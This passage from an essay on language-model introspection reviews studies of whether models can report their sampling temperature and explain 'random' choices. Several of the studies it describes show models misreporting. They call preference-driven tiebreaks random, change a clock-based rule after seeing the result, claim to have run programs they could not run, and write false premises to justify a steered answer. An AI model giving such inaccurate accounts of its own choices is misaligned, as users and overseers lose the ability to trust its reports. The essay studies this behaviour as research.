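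They proposed that introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with unlimited time and equipment might work out almost anything about a network. Asking a model about itself is worthwhile if it can learn with little computation what an outsider could learn only through extensive measurements. If another model can read the same reply and judge it just as well, the first model's report adds nothing to an outside check.

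The one-word answer shows a further problem with the lightweight definition. When the software writes "HIGH" at 1.5, the report is accurate and the temperature made that answer more likely, yet the network had nothing to base it on. Comșa and Shanahan could exclude this case because they require a "relevant" causal connection, and in their own example the connection depends on reasoning about the text, but an outsider could do that reasoning too.

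Zakharova makes a related argument in *Missing the Subject*. A person who feels hungry doesn't wonder whose hunger it is, but a model that reads a strange sentence can conclude that somebody's temperature is high and still be wrong about whose. Zakharova compares the model to a person who rereads their own paragraph and decides they must have been anxious when they wrote it. They may be right, but they would have reasoned the same way about a stranger's paragraph.

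### Factual and crazy sentences

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used these two Gemini models because the original ones were no longer available. They asked each model for a sentence, a factual sentence or a crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each prompt three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, which gave 567 replies per model.

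All four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature. Three of them also answered "HIGH" more often for the imaginary animals than for elephants. Their answers seem to have depended on how strange the sentence was, even when the user had asked for something strange.

Singh and colleagues found a similar confusion in tests of concept injection. They used a prompt to push four open-weight models towards a concept, without changing their activations. The models often reported that someone had tampered with their internal state, even though the instructions explained the difference between the two kinds of influence.

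For the second part of their study, Song and colleagues kept only the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. Each of the four models then judged whether the temperature had been high or low for every model's sentences, including its own, knowing what kind of sentence the user had requested. Their accuracy was no better than chance. The judgments models had made about their own sentences while writing them were no more accurate than another model's.

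The design explains part of this low score. A model that always answers "HIGH" for crazy sentences and "LOW" for factual ones is right half the time on both, since each kind was written equally often at low and high temperatures. Those sentences make up two thirds of the test. Even if the model judged 80 percent of the remaining, neutral sentences correctly, it would score only 60 percent overall. The neutral sentences are the closest to what Comșa and Shanahan tried.

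The comparison between models is also limited because the judges ran at temperature zero, while a model reporting on itself drew its verdict at the temperature under test, which could garble its answer at high settings. And when no model does better than chance, the comparison can't show whether a model that was good at the task would be better at judging itself. The study shows convincingly that these models' reports were unreliable and easy to manipulate. It gives weaker support to the broader claim that models have no special access to anything that would reveal their temperature.

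### Estimating temperature from the logits

Text does contain information about temperature if a reader knows how likely each token was. Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, showed how to extract it. If z is a token's logit, the best estimate is the temperature T at which

Σ z(token that appeared) = Σ (average z expected at temperature T)

where both sums run over every position in the text. In the Yes/No example, "Yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "No" has 0.6. The average logit of the drawn answers should be 1.92 at a temperature of 0.5, 1.72 at 1 and 1.54 at 2. If 100 answers average 1.72, the estimate is therefore 1.

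Mikhaylovskiy generated ten 200-token texts at each temperature in a range up to 2.4. For most models, the estimated temperature was close to the true setting when the logits came from the model that wrote the text. The estimates were poor at very low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text, and at very high ones. Logits from a different model worked reasonably well within the Qwen, Llama and Granite families, but for some other pairs of models the estimates had little or no relation to the true temperature.

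A model computes its own logits as it writes, so with little extra computation it could in principle have an advantage over a different model that has only the text. There is some evidence that a network tracks how surprising its latest token was. But anyone with a copy of the model could get the same logits with about the same amount of computation. The definition that Song and colleagues propose specifies a third party "without special knowledge", but it leaves open whether a copy of the network counts as special knowledge.

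A request for a crazy sentence should also be less likely to skew a temperature estimate based on logits. The request raises the logits of strange words, so their appearance is weaker evidence of a high temperature. The models that Song and colleagues tested showed no sign of correcting for this.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the temperature test on models from 2026. Outsiders can't run it on models that don't let them set the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5 is one such model, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenAI's GPT-5 is another, with its temperature fixed at 1, according to users in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. GPT-5.2 accepts other values when its reasoning is off, according to another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. Researchers can still vary the temperature of open-weight models.

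A fixed setting also makes the question too easy. A model that had read the documentation could correctly report a temperature of 1 without looking at its own text. This wouldn't count as introspection even under the lightweight definition, because the setting would not have caused the report.

Researchers have also compared models with outsiders on other kinds of self-knowledge, with mixed results. In *Looking Inward*, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model did, even one trained on their behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the advantage was small and held only for short tasks. *Me, Myself, and π* likewise found that frontier models predicted themselves better than their peers predicted them. But according to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as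 well.

*The Quine Test* (2026) shows how such a comparison can mislead. A model's description of itself scored 0.904 for faithfulness to its choices, while another model's description, written from a list of those choices, scored 0.771, but the two writers had different information and prompts. When both worked from recorded choices under the same conditions, the scores were 0.852 and 0.846, so the apparent advantage of self-knowledge almost disappeared.

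All four studies are about a model's tendencies, which training largely fixes, and not about how random sampling affected the output in a particular run.

### From the setting to a single word

Mikhaylovskiy's formula also shows why one word is such weak evidence of the temperature. A single "No" has a logit of 0.6, but the expected average is at least 1.3 at any temperature, so the equation has no solution. A single "Yes" has a logit of 2.0, which fits only a temperature of zero. The estimate becomes useful when it adds up many tokens, but the sum doesn't show which of them appeared because of the random draw.

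Knowing the temperature still helps explain wrong answers as a group. At a temperature of 2, the software writes "No" in 33 percent of runs. If it replayed the same random numbers at 0.5, with "Yes" first in the list, it would write "No" in only 6 percent. About five in six of the wrong answers would therefore have been right at the lower setting. The high temperature is a real cause of most of the wrong answers, but the model couldn't tell whether it caused a particular "No", because that depends on the random number.

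A reader also can't use strangeness to identify the words drawn by chance. Gemini's sentence about the stampeding hordes ends with love "hidden in quivering scents". Even if the network gave "quivering" a very low probability, that might still have been the highest of any candidate, and software that always takes the top token would then have written "quivering" too.

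## Choices presented as random that had a cause inside the network

A model can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a choice to chance when the network had almost entirely determined it. When researchers asked Gemma 3 4B for a random integer between 1 and 30 and started its reply with "Answer:", the network gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The software still draws at random from the network's probabilities, but almost every draw produces 17. If a user then asks why the model chose 17 and it replies that it picked at random, the reply leaves out whatever made 17 so probable.

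### Favourite numbers

The figure for Gemma comes from *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026). Most earlier researchers had asked models for numbers many times and counted the answers. Ansari instead computed each number's probability from the logits, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model stops there. The study covered 18 lines of open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Nearly all included both a base model, which continues text, and an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to answer requests.

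To measure how far a model was from choosing evenly among N numbers, Ansari used the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |P(n) − 1/N|

A model's distance from an even distribution is the share of probability that would have to move to make its choices equally likely. For a choice among 30 numbers, it ranges from 0 to 0.967. The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.063, so it chose almost evenly. Gemma 3 4B went from 0.135 before instruction tuning to 0.966 after. Tuning increased the distance in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari could compare.

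For each range, the table shows the number that was most often the top choice among the tuned models. Ansari tested most of these models with two prompt formats, which gave 33 results per range.

| Range | Most common favourite | Results in which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 |

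Tuning concentrates the probability, but not always on the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. In Qwen3 1.7B, the most likely number was 17 before tuning, with a probability of 0.178, and 15 afterwards, with a probability of 0.993. Tuned models almost never gave the first or last number of a range, and they avoided multiples of ten, which base models did not.

People also favour some numbers: in surveys that Ansari cites, 28 percent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked to name a digit. The psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, and so avoid the ends, the middle, even numbers and multiples of three. Models may have learned similar preferences from the examples used to tune them, but Ansari couldn't check because companies don't publish those examples.

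The explanation "I picked it at random" can be wrong for one model and nearly right for another. Tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave 17 a probability of only 7 percent, so when it writes 17, the choice is mostly due to the random draw. The explanation is then fair, although the conversation may look exactly like one with Gemma.

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, showed that editing a single neuron can shift a model's preference for a number. When they set one neuron's activation in Qwen3 4B to zero and asked for a number between 1 and 40, the share of replies that gave 17 rose from 2 to 77 percent. Zeroing any of a hundred other neurons barely changed the probability of 17. In a different test, raising the same neuron's activation just before the answer changed the answer from 17 to 15. Qwen writes these numbers one digit at a time, so the text of both runs was identical through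 the "1", but the network's stored calculations differed and led to different second digits. Huang and Liu leave open where the model's ordinary preference for 17 comes from.

### A birthday the model does not have

Some models write out how they arrive at a random number. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) collected 75,600 replies from six models, including a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with readable reasoning. In about 30 percent of its replies, this model cited personal details, such as a birthday on the 15th or the last digits of a phone number. In about 60 percent, it cited instinct, and occasionally a mood, such as 92 for feeling energetic or 17 for feeling calm. It also often proposed running a short program, and in many cases claimed to have run it, although it could not run programs. These percentages are approximate, and they overlap because one reply could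 try several methods.

Once DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gives its birthday as "the 15th", the network computes its next logits from text that includes that date, which may well make 15 more likely. The invented birthday could then be a cause of the number, even though DeepSeek-R1 has no birthday.

DeepSeek-R1 often gave a different number from the one it had reached in its reasoning. It favoured 7 in the range from 1 to 10, as the other models did, but favoured 5 when prompted in Chinese. Models that wrote no reasoning also favoured 7, so the birthdays and moods mentioned in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning probably explain little of its preference.

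### Choosing with a stated probability

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, found that none of six current models reliably followed instructions such as "choose J with probability 1/4 and F with probability 3/4". In principle, the network only has to assign those probabilities to the two tokens, and sampling at temperature 1 will then produce each token at the requested rate.

Foster used nine probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. When the two letters had unequal probabilities and Gemma 4 31B answered at once, it chose the more likely letter all 23,040 times. Even after writing out their reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A model that followed the instructed probabilities would have chosen the less likely letter in about 166 of 960 replies.

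In a second condition, the models could call a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a letter and how often the model chose it.

| Model, with reasoning | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
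| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

A model that always chose the more likely letter, and split evenly when the two were equally likely, would have an average gap of 15.4 points. Because the samples were limited, even perfect compliance would show a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others. The models therefore did about as well as they could with the tool. They can apply a random number that appears in the text, as in "0.31 is more than 0.25, so F". The sampling software's random number never appears in the text, so the network would have to set its own probabilities correctly to benefit from it.

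Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be what keeps models from flipping coins at a stated probability. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B was good at rejecting wrong probabilities for a set of 100 computer-generated coin flips, but its own flips matched the stated probability poorly and contained too many ones. Stating the probabilities of both outcomes in the prompt, instead of only the probability of a one, halved the total error.

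When nothing in the instructions favours either option, the order of the options can determine which one a model chooses. When both letters were assigned a probability of one half, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the letter named in the instruction in 35 percent of replies if that letter was listed first and in 67 percent if it was listed second. The overall rate was 51 percent, which looks like a fair coin when the two orders are combined. Foster also had the models play a two-player game. In the version where the payoffs favoured neither action, all six models chose the first-listed action at least 96 percent of the time in one of the two roles. Labels also affected the choice. When Nemotron answered immediately, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

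Foster had used each order and label equally often, so these effects cancelled out in the totals. Anyone who saw only the totals could have concluded that the models were choosing at random. Similarly, position affected which of the identical pairs of stockings the shoppers chose, and none of them mentioned it.

Showing the models their earlier choices made the totals look better but the sequences less random. Gemma 4 made 48 sequences of ten choices between two letters, each with a probability of one half, and every sequence contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48 sequences.

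### Breaking a tie for a group of friends

In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences influence picks that it presents as random. They listed 100 things that friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from a hike to a hunting trip, and asked each model to rate each activity 20 times from 0 (strongly dislike) to 100 (strongly prefer). In new conversations, a user then asked the model to settle a tie between two of the activities "completely at random" and without considering any preferences. Each model received 10,000 such pairs.

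If the picks had been random, how often an activity was picked would have been unrelated to its rating. The table gives the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. In two of the conditions, the model had a tool, either a clock or a fair coin.

| Model and reasoning effort | No tool | Clock | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
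| GPT-5.5, high | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

None of the correlations in the coin column differs clearly from zero. More reasoning also reduced the bias, and neither Claude model showed any at maximum effort.

The clock returned the time to a millionth of a second, so a model could have used it like a coin flip by deciding in advance that, for example, an even last digit meant the first option. Instead, the models often read the clock first and made up the rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run it took an even reading to mean the first option, which was the mountain. In another run that rule would have selected the nightclub, and the model used a different rule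 that selected the mountain again. Occasionally a model announced a rule beforehand and changed it after seeing the time. A coin gives a model less opportunity to do this, perhaps because heads for the first option is such an obvious rule.

Betley and colleagues used another model to classify what the reasoning and final answers disclosed. For these commercial models, they mostly had summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text. The summaries rarely disclosed a preference and usually described the pick as random, or as close to random as a language model could manage. The final answers almost never disclosed a preference. In many examples, the reasoning ended with a decision to choose one activity deliberately, but the answer then suggested that the choice had been entirely random.

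The researchers estimated how many picks were biased with a simple model. Suppose a share b of picks always goes to the preferred activity and the rest split evenly. The preferred activity then wins with frequency

p = b + (1 − b)/2, so b = 2p − 1

If one of two options wins 70 percent of the time, the formula counts 40 percent of the picks as biased. It does not identify which ones, and whether a single pick was biased may have no clear answer. Suppose one draw decides, and the network gives a hike a probability of 0.7 and a nightclub 0.3. "It was random" is a fair account of why the nightclub won if it is drawn, but if the hike is drawn, that explanation omits that the network had made the hike more than twice as likely.

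The ratings might also reflect what the models considered good for the user rather than what they preferred. To check, Betley and colleagues collected a second set of ratings for how good each activity would be for the user's welfare and reputation. The two sets were closely related, but when the researchers held one constant, preference usually explained the picks better. A tour of a slaughterhouse, for example, had an average welfare rating, but the models rated it low on preference and seldom picked it. For Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, welfare explained the picks better. Whether the cause was preference or a judgment about the user's welfare, the network's assessment of the activities influenced a pick that the model called random.

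Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found the same pattern in choices that could do more harm. They had models choose between people or groups with too little information, for example whether a school should hire Mary or James to teach mathematics. When the models said they were choosing at random, or were told to, their choices were still far from even.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

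*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tests whether a model reaches its answer through the reasoning it writes out first, as readers naturally assume. The study used four kinds of yes/no question and five Gemma and Qwen models of up to 9 billion parameters. The researchers recorded the activations just before the reasoning began, averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other. They then predicted the model's answer to a new question from how closely its activations lined up with this difference.

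| Task | Score across the five models (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Simple logic puzzles | 0.688 to 0.878 |

Answers to the logic puzzles were the hardest to predict, and reasoning helped most on those puzzles. It raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent, so the model was apparently working out many of the answers as it wrote. Reasoning seemed to matter less on the other tasks. Replacing it with three dots changed no more than 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

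They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations at every token after the question, to push correct answers towards wrong ones. This changed answers more often than a push of equal size in an unrelated direction. In one example, a model was asked whether a sentence about sports was plausible and was pushed towards "yes". It wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

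The researchers had GPT-5-mini sort the reasoning behind the wrong answers. In a sample of 200, it found 47 cases like the one about Messi, where a false premise supported the answer. In another 40, the premises were true but did not support the answer. For example, one model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, but then rejected a statement saying so. Another 108 had both faults. These counts are approximate, since a second round of sorting gave the same label only 81.5 percent of the time.

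The experiment doesn't prove that the models had decided in advance, because the push continued while they wrote the final answer and may have acted partly on the answer itself. Results for models trained to reason at length are mixed. With gpt-oss-20b, the researchers could predict answers well only for anachronisms, and pushing the activations changed hardly any answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different decision, whether to call a software tool. They could read it from the activations of reasoning models, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

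There is tentative evidence that a choice between two options can also be in place before the reply begins. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B had to pick one of two tasks. The researchers copied its activations at the marker that ends the user's turn and pasted them into a run with the same tasks in reverse order. This flipped the choice in most of the orderings they tried, but only within a narrow range of layers.

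### How close this comes to the split-brain patient

P.S. pointed at a shovel because his right hemisphere had seen snow, but he left the snow out when he explained his choice aloud. The tiebreaker picks are similar. The model's high rating for hiking is a reason to pick the hike, and probably helped cause the pick, but the model tells the user that the pick was random. In both cases, the missing information can be obtained another way. P.S.'s right hemisphere could spell out answers with Scrabble letters, and a model that has just called its pick random will, in a separate conversation, give ratings that predict such picks.

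The Messi example is even closer to P.S.'s case, because the model gave a false reason that fitted the result, as P.S. did, whereas the tiebreaker models denied having any reason. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had no access to the snow scene, because surgeons had cut the connection that would have carried it. A language model has no such cut. The same network computes the preference and the reply, and it can read its own reasoning. When that reasoning deliberately settles on the hike and the answer calls the pick random, confabulation is a poor name for the false account, since the true cause was in the text available to the model when it wrote the answer.

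A cause inside the network is not always a reason that an honest report could give. Foster's models chose an action because it came first in the list, which did not make it a better action. A model that admitted this would be describing a habit, like a shopper who said she took the pair on the right because it was on the right.
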